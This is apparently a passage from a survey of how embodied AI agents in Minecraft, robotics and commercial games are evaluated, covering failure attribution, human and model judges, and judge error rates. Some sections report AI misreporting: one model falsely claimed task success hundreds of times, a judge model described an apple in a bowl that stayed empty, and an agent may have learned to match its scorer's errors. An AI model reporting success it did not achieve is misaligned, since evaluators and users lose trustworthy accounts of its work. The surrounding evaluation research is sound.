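Conditional robustness, the share of its clean successes that a model retains under interruptions, can also hide how badly the model resumes tasks. Qwen's share was larger than GPT-6.1 Sol's, but the two models had completed different sets of clean tasks. Qwen's set probably included few tasks with several robots, which it was very bad at resuming.

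### Planners that share a controller

Minecraft researchers often compare planners by connecting them to the same low-level controller. *MineEvolve* (2026) compares five agents on 70 tasks. Four of them use STEVE-1, while Optimus-2 keeps its own controller. The results with GPT-5.5 as the language model were:

| Agent | Controller | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | STEVE-1 | 61.3% | 11.9% |
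| JARVIS-1 | STEVE-1 | 72.4% | 25.1% |
| Optimus-1 | STEVE-1 | 75.3% | 31.4% |
| Optimus-2 | Its own | 75.6% | 35.7% |
| MineEvolve | STEVE-1 | 77.0% | 40.2% |

Because DEPS and MineEvolve use the same controller, the 28-point difference between them on harder tasks must come from how they plan, remember and respond to failures. MineEvolve's lead over Optimus-2 is harder to interpret because both the planner and the controller differ. MineEvolve's score of 40.2% does not measure how often its plans are valid, since STEVE-1 may fail to carry out a good plan. Sharing a controller is a fair way to compare planners, but the scores would change with a different controller, as they did for SayCan's planner.

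### When the skills are too good

When an agent's skills are more reliable, its score reflects planning more than execution, but the planning also becomes easier. An agent whose skills often fail has to choose steps it can perform reliably, check whether they worked and change the plan when they didn't. If every skill works, an agent that never checks will do just as well as one that does.

Bernat and colleagues partly address this with their scheduled faults. But when a grasp fails in MAGMA-Bench, the object stays where it was, so the agent can try again. A real robot may knock over or drop the object, and then the old plan no longer works. The schedule is also the same for every agent, whereas a real robot's failures depend on what it attempts. Bernat and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly describe robots whose models handle everything from camera images to movement.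 Such models may not produce a separate plan to grade.

An experiment in *MineEvolve* suggests how much this kind of adaptation can matter. It kept the controller and the language model the same and changed only what the agent learned from after each step. When the agent learned only whether the step had succeeded, it completed 27.1% of the harder tasks. When it also had the type of failure, the changes in its inventory and any sign that it was stuck, it completed 37.1%. With a controller that never got stuck or failed, the extra information would have been of little use, and the two versions might have scored about the same.

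## How can an evaluator find out which part caused a failure?

Separate scores for planning and execution can show which of the two is weaker over many episodes, but not why a particular episode failed or what a developer should fix first. Most agents also have parts that recognise objects, remember earlier events and decide when to stop, and any of these may be at fault. To find the cause, an evaluator can replace a part and rerun the test, score more than one outcome per episode, or watch recordings and label the mistakes.

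### Swapping in a perfect part

In oracle replacement, an evaluator runs the same tasks twice, once with the ordinary agent and once with one part made perfect. In a simulator, the perfect part is usually a program that reads the simulator's internal records. For example, a perfect detector returns the true list of objects in view. The rise in the score shows how much the agent would gain if that part were perfect and nothing else changed. Bernat and colleagues used this method to test how well a model keeps track of its goals.

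It is tempting to treat each rise as that part's share of the blame. Suppose an agent with a planner and a controller attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

| What goes wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Only the planner fails | 5 |
| Only the controller fails | 5 |
| Both fail | 80 |

The agent finishes 10% of its tasks. It would finish 15% with either a perfect planner or a perfect controller, and all of them with both. The separate gains add up to 10 points, but the joint gain is 90, because in 80% of tasks both parts are at fault and fixing only one doesn't help. An evaluator who replaced only one part at a time might conclude that neither matters much.

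The gain credited to each part also depends on the order of the repairs. If the developer fixes the planner first, that repair adds 5 points and fixing the controller then adds 85. If the developer starts with the controller, the figures are reversed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over both orders and credits each part with 45 points, but no single repair adds 45 points. To see how the parts interact, the evaluator has to test all four combinations of ordinary and perfect parts.

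In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested repairs separately and together on a system that writes captions for photographs. One part lists what is in the picture, another writes candidate captions, and a third picks the best. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of each part. The share of satisfactory captions, originally 57.8%, rose by 10.2 percentage points with a corrected list, 1.5 with corrected candidates and 15.8 with a corrected choice. These gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained from all the corrections together. The joint test was needed to show that the parts interacted little on average.

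A repair can make the result worse. When the workers corrected only the activities in the list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. In another case, the picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and a worker removed a computer that the system had wrongly listed. The new caption was worse because it described a person, since the caption writer rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely.

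### PARTNR with and without perfect parts

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, tested a simulated robot and a simulated person who do household chores together, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plans for each of them separately. It reads a text description of the house and picks skills such as "navigate" and "open". The researchers compared learned skills with perfect ones, and a description built from camera images with one taken from the simulator:

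| Skills | Description of the house | Full success | Sub-goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | From the simulator | 73% | 86% |
| Learned | From the simulator | 57% | 76% |
| Learned | From camera images | 30% | 56% |

Replacing perfect skills with learned ones lowered full success by 16 points, from 73% to 57%, and adding real perception lowered it by another 27, to 30%. But Chang and colleagues did not test perfect skills with real perception, so these figures depend on the order of the changes. If real perception also cut success by nearly half for a robot with perfect skills, success would fall from 73% to about 38%, and switching to learned skills would then reduce it by only 8 points.

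Partial credit makes the flaws in skills and perception look less serious. From the first row to the last, full success falls by 43 points, but the sub-goal score falls by only 30.

Even with perfect skills and perception, 27% of episodes failed. Chang and colleagues attribute such failures to planning. The model left out steps, did them in the wrong order, undid finished work or moved the wrong object. Having one model plan for both the robot and the person raised success only from 73% to 74%, but it shortened the average episode from 3,295 simulation steps to 2,298. Telling that model where every object was left success at 74% and shortened the average episode to 1,347 simulation steps. Under a tighter time limit, these changes might have raised success more.

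Chang and colleagues also replaced the simulated person with real people, and success rose to 91%. An evaluator can learn little about the robot from this result, because the robot did only 16% of the work and people working alone finished 93% of the tasks. Replacing one part doesn't reveal the other parts' mistakes if the replacement can make up for them.

### Perfect parts that cause failures

A part that is assumed to be perfect can also cause failures. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a planner, with a program carrying out the steps it chose. Astra succeeded in 77.8% of 800 episodes, but some of the failures came from the program. According to the instructions, the gripper reopens after pressing a button, but the program never reopened it, so the model kept repeating the press. In another task, the robot had to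 press a button at the right moment, but the program's waiting skill stopped the clock just before that moment.

Evaluators can also make a perfect part worse by a controlled amount to see how much accuracy the agent needs. In *PRISM* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 74% of 45 tasks when it received the true list of visible objects. It completed 64% when the researchers randomly removed 40% of the objects from the list, and 62% with a real vision model. The last two results differ by only about one task, but *PRISM* suggests that the vision model did worse because its errors were systematic. An object removed at random will probably reappear on the next list, whereas a vision model may miss the same mug every time.

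### Finishing a task and knowing it

An evaluator can identify some failures without replacing any part of the agent, by recording more about how each episode ends. For example, an agent may turn on a lamp and then keep walking around because it doesn't recognise that the task is complete. Many tests score this the same as never finding the lamp. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark built to distinguish these two failures.

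VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight kinds of task. The simplest tasks are clicking on a visible object, walking up to one, finding an object, and stating whether an object is open or closed (or on or off). The rest combine these steps with handling objects, such as opening a container, taking something out and putting it elsewhere. The agent sees only first-person images and gets no signal that an action has worked. To end an episode, it must send a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open".

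Each episode gets two scores. World completion, $W$, is 1 if the goal condition holds in the simulator at the end. Benchmark success, $B$, is 1 if $W$ is 1 and the agent has also sent a correct report. Chen and colleagues use the scores and the reports to distinguish four outcomes:

- verified success, where the agent reaches the goal and reports it correctly
- post-attainment drift, where the agent reaches the goal but carries on without reporting until its steps run out
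- unsupported commitment, where the agent's report contradicts the state of the world
- missed execution, where the agent never completes the task

They tested 20 models. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 1,000, for five of them:

| Model | Goal met ($W$) | Goal met and correctly reported ($B$) | Goal met, no report | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
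| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL met the goal almost equally often, but their success rates differ by 19.7 points. In half of the episodes in which InternVL met the goal, it never sent a report. It spent most of the remaining steps in those episodes moving around, and better movement skills would not have made those episodes succeed.

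A model can have a small gap between $W$ and $B$ and still judge its own work badly. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only 4.1 points, but it falsely claimed success 650 times. It seldom met the goal, so it had few chances to lose credit by failing to report success. In 88% of its false claims, it had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such a model has misjudged the scene or reports success by default to end the episode.

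$W$ also includes credit for doing nothing. If the task is to state whether a microwave is open, the goal condition already holds as long as the microwave stays in view. These tasks make up an eighth of the benchmark, so they can raise a model's $W$ by as much as 12.5 points.

The separation also depends on the form of the report. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a smaller model, had a $W$ of 94.4% on these tasks but a $B$ of zero, because it always answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "on". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may bring out failures that would not appear if the agent only had to stop.

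Chen and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if every episode had ended with "success" and nothing else had changed. InternVL's $B$ would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, which confirms that missing reports had greatly lowered its score. Claude Sonnet 4's would have fallen from 21.1% to 16.0%. A simple explanation for this fall is that "success" is never the right answer on tasks that ask whether something is open or on. On all other tasks, always reporting success makes $B$ equal to $W$, so it cannot lower the score. This explanation is simpler than Chen and colleagues' view that the fall confirms that the model's reports don't match the world.

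### What action feedback repaired

A model might fail to report only because it uses up its steps walking into furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling ten models, after each action, whether their path was blocked and whether they had tried to use an object from too far away. They still did not tell the models whether the task was complete.

Four of them improved a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $W$ rose by 13.9 points and its $B$ by 13.0, while Doubao and two Qwen models gained about 12 points in $B$. These models had mostly reported correctly when they reached the goal, so reaching it more often was enough to raise their scores.

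For the other six models, $B$ rose by at most 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it met the goal only 2.7 points more often and ran out of steps without reporting more often. InternVL's path was blocked 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it still ended about two thirds of its episodes without a report. Its $W$ did not rise either, so the experiment does not show how it would report if it could carry out the tasks well.

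### Labelling recordings

End-of-episode scores don't show what went wrong during the episode, so researchers often watch recordings to find out. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, ten for each of 50 tasks. The experts noted the causes of error for each sub-goal, and the researchers grouped these causes into ten categories.

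Three of these resemble planning failures: mixing up two tasks, mixing up objects, and doing steps in the wrong order. The other seven are abrupt stops, poor navigation, collisions, failed grasps, bad placement, mishandled objects, and failure at other skills, such as opening a door. Failed grasps affected the most tasks. Often the object, such as a book, lay flat on a table, and the robot would have had to slide it to the edge before picking it up. In another failure, the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack.

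That ranking counts each kind of failure at most once per task. When Rasouli and colleagues counted every occurrence, mistakes in the order of steps overtook collisions and almost matched placement failures. A developer might set different priorities depending on whether they look at how many tasks a problem affects or how often it occurs.

Labels also depend on who assigns them. Rasouli and colleagues divided the videos among the experts, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed about the same video. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026), two annotators agreed on 143 of 150 cases, but they were mainly distinguishing grasping failures from planning failures. Agreement would probably be lower with ten overlapping categories. If a robot cannot open a cabinet because it has an object in each hand, one expert might label this a failure to open the door, while another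 might label it a mistake in the order of steps.

Annotators also need a rule for episodes with several mistakes. Suppose the robot in this example puts one object down, opens the cabinet and then drops the other. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) labels each failed episode by the earliest error that the robot did not fix, so this one would be a manipulation failure. Someone who looked for the first visible mistake would blame the order of steps. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that studies of software agents also use different rules. Some mark the earliest error from which the agent never recovers, and others also mark the first sign of trouble, so their counts are hard to compare.

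The cause an evaluator identifies also depends on the categories available. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorted 301 failed checklist items into planning, memory and execution, and found execution the hardest, especially handling objects. Its memory category includes cases where the agent had seen an object but retrieved the wrong location for it. Without that category, an evaluator would probably count the same failure as poor planning or navigation.

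### Symptoms and causes

Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MineNPC-Task*, classified the failures of a Minecraft assistant running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Eight experienced players gave it 44 tasks of their own, which it divided into 216 subtasks. It failed 71 of these, or 33%. The researchers list the recurring problems:

| Problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| Errors in the code it wrote or ran | 24 |
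| Missing or misused tools and items | 10 |
| Misunderstood context | 7 |
| Unclear references, such as "the block I'm looking at" | 6 |
| Navigation | 5 |

These add up to 52, which leaves 19 failures outside the list. The categories also describe where a failure became visible, which may not be where it began. For example, one code error was a demand for "NaN" cobblestone. Programs produce NaN, or "not a number", when a calculation has no valid result. The plan may never have specified a quantity, or the code may have lost it. Mohan Doss and colleagues report the failures "without assuming causality".

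Their players sometimes came closer to finding a cause. After a task failed, five of the eight got it to work by simplifying it, clarifying it or guiding the assistant, for instance by giving it coordinates. If the assistant succeeds once it has the coordinates, it probably failed earlier because it couldn't find the place.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) also treats its labels as descriptions of behaviour. If a robot closes a cabinet and then tries to put an object inside, the label is "planning failure", even if the robot closed the door well. If something blocks the view at the decisive moment, the label is "indeterminate". These rules make labels more consistent, but they cannot show what happened inside the policy.

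*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes a robot that sometimes tried to pick up books before putting the storage box in position. The developers found that the part of its model that tracks the current stage of the task had the stage right, but the part that produces movements had failed to follow it. Improving the stage tracker would not have helped, even though the mistake looks like bad planning.

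### How early failures hide later ones

An agent can fail at a step only if it reaches that step. Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times, and in 40 of them it does the steps in the wrong order and never reaches the part that needs careful handling. Half of the other 60 attempts fail at that part, which makes 30 handling failures. The developers then reduce the order errors to 10 and improve the robot's handling, so that it fails in only 40% of the attempts that get that far. Now 90 attempts reach this part and 36 fail there. Handling failures have risen from 30 to 36, although the robot has become better at handling.

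Something similar may have happened between the 2025 and 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenges. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* compares the team's two policies on ten tasks that it reviewed in both years. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. When an episode had several reasons for failure, the team divided it equally among them, which is why the counts are fractions:

| Reason for failure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
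| Wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |
| Poor dexterity, such as inaccurate grasping | 29.8 | 32.2 |

The developers traced many of the 2025 order errors to their training data. Human operators had often kept moving after finishing a task, and the policy had learned from those frames. For 2026, the developers cut the recordings at the moment of success. Fewer episodes then ended early because of order errors or falls, so more reached the difficult handling steps. The count of dexterity failures rose, although the developers say the robot recovered from handling mistakes better than before.

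In VIGIL, harder tasks can also hide failures to report. When InternVL only had to click on a visible object, it met the goal in 79.2% of episodes but succeeded in 16.0%, a gap of 63 points. When it had to clear an obstacle first, it met the goal in 1.6% and succeeded in 0.8%. An evaluator who tested InternVL only on the harder tasks would have seen almost no sign of its reporting problem.

To correct for this, an evaluator can divide the failures at each step by the number of episodes that reached it. In the first example, the handling failure rate would then fall from 50% to 40%, as it should. The evaluator can also start the test at the step in question, as Shridhar and colleagues did by replaying an expert's demonstration. The BEHAVIOR team saves the simulator's state every 30 steps, so it can restart an episode shortly before a failure and try a different action.

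### One episode, several possible causes

Even detailed records may not show why a single episode failed. One example comes from *LOLPlay*'s Warwick task, which gives the agent 12 minutes to kill a monster (a Voidgrub) and then destroy a tower. GPT-6 Astra, at medium reasoning effort, received a screenshot of Warwick fighting Voidgrubs at 9:16 on the game clock. Its next response took 144.6 seconds, during which Warwick killed a Voidgrub at 9:20 and died at 9:32.

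Astra's response included a click on a point in the fight, but the fight had ended long before. By the next screenshot, at 11:42, Warwick was back at his base and an inactivity warning covered that point on the screen. The tower was still standing. The episode passed only the check for killing the Voidgrub, one of its three checks.

The delay is the most obvious possible cause, since it used up most of the remaining time. But Warwick died only 16 seconds after the screenshot. At its average response time for this setting, 8.4 seconds, Astra would have had one or two chances to save him, and it might not have used them. Starting the fight may also have been a mistake, or Astra may have had no workable plan for the tower.

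The 144.6 seconds include network delays and repeated requests as well as the model's computation, so the model may not have caused the delay. The records also don't show when the warning appeared or which clicks it blocked. For these reasons, *LOLPlay* doesn't conclude that the delay alone caused the death or the failure. Rerunning the task many times, with and without pausing the game during each request, would show how much delays lower Astra's chance of success, but not whether this delay caused this failure.

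## Who decides whether a goal with no fixed end state was met?

A person or a model has to judge whether a Minecraft house is attractive, because the game doesn't record that. League of Legends does record when a tower falls, so nobody had to decide whether Warwick had destroyed one.

### The BASALT competitions

In 2021 and 2022, researchers ran contests called MineRL BASALT, in which teams built Minecraft agents for four tasks that are hard to specify in code. As Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, teams received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* gives the instructions for 2022:

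- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it.
- Build "a beautiful waterfall" in the mountains within five minutes and take a "scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode.
- Build a pen next to a village house within five minutes, with a gate and at least two animals of the same kind inside.
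- Build a house in the style of the village within 12 minutes, in a suitable place, and then turn around slowly to show it.

In the last two tasks, the agent must also avoid harming the village, for example by taking animals from existing pens.

A program could not easily check whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house fits the village, so the organisers used human judges. A judge watched two videos of different agents attempting the same task in the same world, then said which agent had done better. In *BEDD*, a collection of these judgments, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) argue that scoring each video separately would be harder. A judge would have to decide how much a half-built pen is worth, then apply the same standard to every other video.

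A rating system called TrueSkill turned the answers into scores. It describes each agent's skill with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected. The uncertainty shrinks as an agent takes part in more comparisons. The older Elo system, used in chess, doesn't provide this uncertainty.

To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each agent's estimate $x$ on a task:

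$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' estimates on that task. An agent's overall score is the average of its four $z$ values. The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents small differences from producing large scores when all the agents perform similarly. Without it, if $\sigma$ were 0.1, an agent only 0.1 above the mean would score a full point.

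These were the results in 2022 for the top two teams, two expert players, an agent that the organisers had trained to imitate the recordings, and an agent that acted at random:

| Task | Expert 2 | Expert 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Imitation baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
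| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

The ratings compare each agent with that year's field, so GoUp's 1.11 for houses doesn't measure how often it built one. For the same reason, we can't measure progress between years by comparing the 2021 winner's average of 0.67 with GoUp's 0.73.

### What the winners could do

In 2021, no team made much progress on the house-building task, and all the teams had similar ratings. Shah and colleagues report that even on the cave task, which they had meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

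GoUp did better on houses in 2022 by scripting the construction. Its agent walked around until a trained model recognised flat ground, then ran fixed sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and door. Judges preferred its houses to other agents' houses, but that isn't evidence that the agent could work out what a house in the local style should look like.

The judges also answered more specific questions about each pair of videos. Their answers showed Milani and colleagues that GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as the experts, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. On the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves but often failed to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak part. No agent beat the experts on any question.

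Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check whether the judges' answers make sense. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, for the same reason that an idle agent passes preservation checks.

Human judges often couldn't pick a winner. In 2022, they called 28% of cave comparisons and 44% of house comparisons a draw. The draw rate was 80% in 2021, but some of the drop may be because the organisers replaced a small group of contractors with online workers. They also required the workers to give a written reason for each choice, and discarded 417 poor answers.

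BASALT's results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon in just over 27 hours, writing their own programs to control their characters. But a program can check whether the dragon is dead, so the run doesn't show whether the same agents could build a house that people would like.

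### Models as judges

The 3,049 valid comparisons from 2022 took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each. An automatic judge would greatly reduce that time.

Fan and colleagues, who created MineDojo's creative tasks, also built an early judge called MineCLIP, which scores how well a video clip matches a description. Zheng and colleagues compared MineCLIP with the judge in their own Minecraft benchmark, MCU. That judge uses the vision-language model GPT-4o.

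In MCU, GPT-4o judges each video in two stages. It first reads the task and writes down what to look for under six headings, such as which steps are critical and which materials are suitable. It then receives these criteria with one out of every 30 frames of the video. For each heading, it must cite evidence from the frames and choose a grade from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1), in steps of 0.25.

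To test the judge, Zheng and colleagues asked 20 expert players to compare pairs of videos and to rate individual ones. The table shows how closely the model agreed with them:

| Heading | What the judge looks for | Pairs (F1) | Ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Completing the critical steps | 84% | 0.78 |
| Action control | Avoiding unrelated actions | 96% | 0.76 |
| Material usage | Choosing and using materials well | 91% | 0.70 |
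| Task efficiency | Avoiding repetition | 92% | 0.75 |
| Error recognition | Noticing and correcting mistakes | 86% | 0.68 |
| Creative attempts | Trying new approaches | 100% | 0.63 |

Zheng and colleagues report the average F1 score, 91.5%, as the judge's agreement with people. But the judge did worst on task progress, the criterion closest to whether the agent did the job. The comparison also covers only the 236 pairs in which a person picked a winner, and excludes those the players marked "tie" or "both are bad". BASALT's judges often called a draw, so the excluded pairs may include many of the hardest cases.

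The correlations are more informative because Zheng and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another. But a high correlation doesn't show that the grades are at the right level. A judge that scored every video exactly 0.25 too high would still have a perfect correlation.

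MineCLIP was much worse than GPT-4o at picking the video with more progress, with an average F1 of 35% against 84%. Both scored 73% on mining tasks, but MineCLIP scored zero on exploration. On crafting, GPT-4o scored 62%, lower than two open models using the same method, which scored 73% and 80%.

A judge model can also predict its labels accurately without having learned much about the task. One BASALT team in 2021 trained a model to predict which of two clips was better. To save time, the team generated the labels automatically, always marking human play as better than the agent's and later clips as better than earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training an agent to score well on the model's predictions brought no visible improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that good and bad clips were easy to tell apart without knowing what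 the task required.

### How DeepMind judged SIMA

Even a goal with a clear end state may need a judge, because commercial games rarely give researchers access to their internal records. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which introduced the first SIMA agent, describes a test in the space game No Man's Sky in which human judges watched recordings and decided whether the player had followed the instruction. The researchers did not tell the judges which recordings showed a human player.

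The judges passed people 60% of the time, SIMA 34%, and a version of SIMA that was not given the instructions 11%. Some people failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining tool. Judges also disagreed about ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not have scored 100%.

The SIMA Team used three kinds of check for SIMA 2. In research environments, including MineDojo, a program read the state of the game. In commercial games, a program looked for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had picked up an item. When neither method worked, five people rated each video.

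They also made the on-screen checks stricter. For some tasks, the text had to stay visible for several seconds, so an agent that opened the right menu and immediately closed it would fail. Other tasks limited how much the agent could do after finishing, to test whether it recognised that it was done. The first SIMA scored lower under the new rules.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports overall completion rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. SIMA 2 was still the version that Moufarek and Bolton presented in *From Atari to EVE Online* (August 2026).

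The human success rate depends on who takes the test. The SIMA Team used experienced players for the games in SIMA 2's training. For two games that were new to the agent, the team recruited people who had never played them. These players completed about 32% of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 19% in Minecraft. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people more often ran out of time, while agents more often explored badly.

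### Agents that choose or mark their own work

An agent that chooses its own goals can raise its success rate without becoming more capable. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of easy goals and 10% of hard ones. It scores 50% on an equal mix, but 82% if it picks easy goals nine times out of ten.

If the agent decides when it has succeeded, a false "done" counts as a success. In the VIGIL tests, Claude Sonnet 4 would have had a success rate of at least 65% by its own reports, but it met the goal in only 25% of episodes. The SIMA Team also lists verifying goals on long tasks among SIMA 2's weaknesses.

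When SIMA 2 trained in ASKA, Gemini models both proposed the tasks and judged the results. One proposed tasks that the agent could probably achieve from its current position. Another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2, which is itself a Gemini model, then trained on the scored attempts. Choosing achievable tasks is sensible for training, but the success rate on them would be a poor measure of ability.

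To measure improvement, the SIMA Team trained the agent on a fixed set of tasks. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced players.

The Gemini model that gave these scores had also supplied the training signal, so some of the gain could have come from the agent learning to match that model's scoring, including any systematic errors. The team had adjusted the model's instructions to match people's preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

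The best evidence that the agent improved comes from a separate test. After training on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent followed a person's instructions through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a result that doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment.

### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts every success but also 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. The reported success rate is 19%, and nearly half of the reported successes are false.

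More generally, if the true success rate is $s$ and the judge accepts a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, the reported rate is

$$R = s\,t + (1-s)\,f$$

False acceptances matter most when the agent is weak, because there are more failures to accept. The table adds a judge with error rates from *Guardian* (2025), which describes a model trained to detect robot failures. In its developers' tests, the model recognised 91% of successful executions but also accepted 24% of failed ones.

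| Judge | True success rate | Reported rate | False share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 100% of successes, 10% of failures | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| Accepts 100% of successes, 10% of failures | 50% | 55% | 9% |
| Accepts 91% of successes, 24% of failures | 10% | 31% | 70% |
| Accepts 91% of successes, 24% of failures | 50% | 58% | 21% |

These errors also make agents look more alike. With Guardian's error rates, true success rates of 10% and 20% would be measured as about 31% and 37%. If one agent's failures look more convincing than another's, the judge could rank them in the wrong order.

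*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 model judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%.

One source has 30 kitchen recordings, all of failed attempts. Gemini 3 Flash judged 60% of them successful in one run and 43% in another. An evaluator who trusted it would have reported that the robot succeeded about half the time, though it never did. Thirty recordings are too few for a precise error rate, but other judges also accepted many failures. Gemma-4-31B, the second-best judge overall, accepted 27%.

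Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the video was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. They looked at only a small share of the errors, so they don't claim to have measured how common this is.

The judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks. Zooming in on the important part of the picture raised Gemini's average by only about two points.

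*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy can hide a judge's errors when most attempts have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, one of the judges in FailBench, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

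A judge's accuracy on one type of robot may not carry over to another. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of the same type of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, the judge was slightly worse than the model it started from at ranking successes above failures.

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them by solving the equation for $s$:

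$$s = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

With the first judge in the table, a reported success rate of 19% becomes $(0.19-0.10)/(1-0.10) = 10\%$. This correction is reliable only if the judge's error rates were measured on the same kind of video as the one being evaluated, so evaluators should have people label a random sample of their own recordings, including some that the judge rejected.

### When a rubric is more useful than a yes or no

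A yes-or-no verdict works for measuring how often an agent completes a task, but a rubric that grades several aspects separately is better for finding out how the agent went about it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent called GROOT scored 0.85 for task progress on sleeping in a bed, but only 0.40 for action control. It usually got most of the way to sleeping but took many unnecessary actions, which its success rate alone would not have shown.

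Rubrics also suit qualities that come in degrees. A house can fit its village more or less well, so scoring the fit makes more sense than a yes-or-no judgment, and the scores can separate agents that would all pass or all fail. Pairwise comparisons can also separate these agents, but they can't show whether the better house is good.

Combining the grades into one number can rank an agent that makes little progress above one that completes the task. For example, an agent that scores 0.25 for task progress and 0.75 under each of MCU's other five headings averages 0.67, while an agent that completes the task but scores 0.5 under each of the other headings averages 0.58. The SIMA 2 judge's pass mark of 50 has a similar weakness, because the score combines whether the agent finished the task with how directly it went about it.

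For a goal like the village house, a program could check whether the agent damaged the existing houses or ran out of time, and people or a tested model could then judge the style and location of what it built.

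## How do the interface, outside help and number of attempts change the result?

An agent's score also depends on what it can see, what actions it can take, how much help it gets and how many attempts it is allowed. Changing any of these can let a model finish a task on which it previously made no progress.

### What the agent sees and which actions it has

SIMA 2 plays Minecraft by taking in video frames and outputting key presses and mouse movements. Voyager, an influential 2023 Minecraft agent, used GPT-4 without images. Its software gave GPT-4 a text description of the game, including the agent's position, health and inventory and the blocks and creatures nearby. GPT-4 replied with short programs built from ready-made commands for jobs such as mining a block or crafting an item, and these commands handled the walking, aiming and menus. When a program failed, GPT-4 received the error message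 and wrote a new version.

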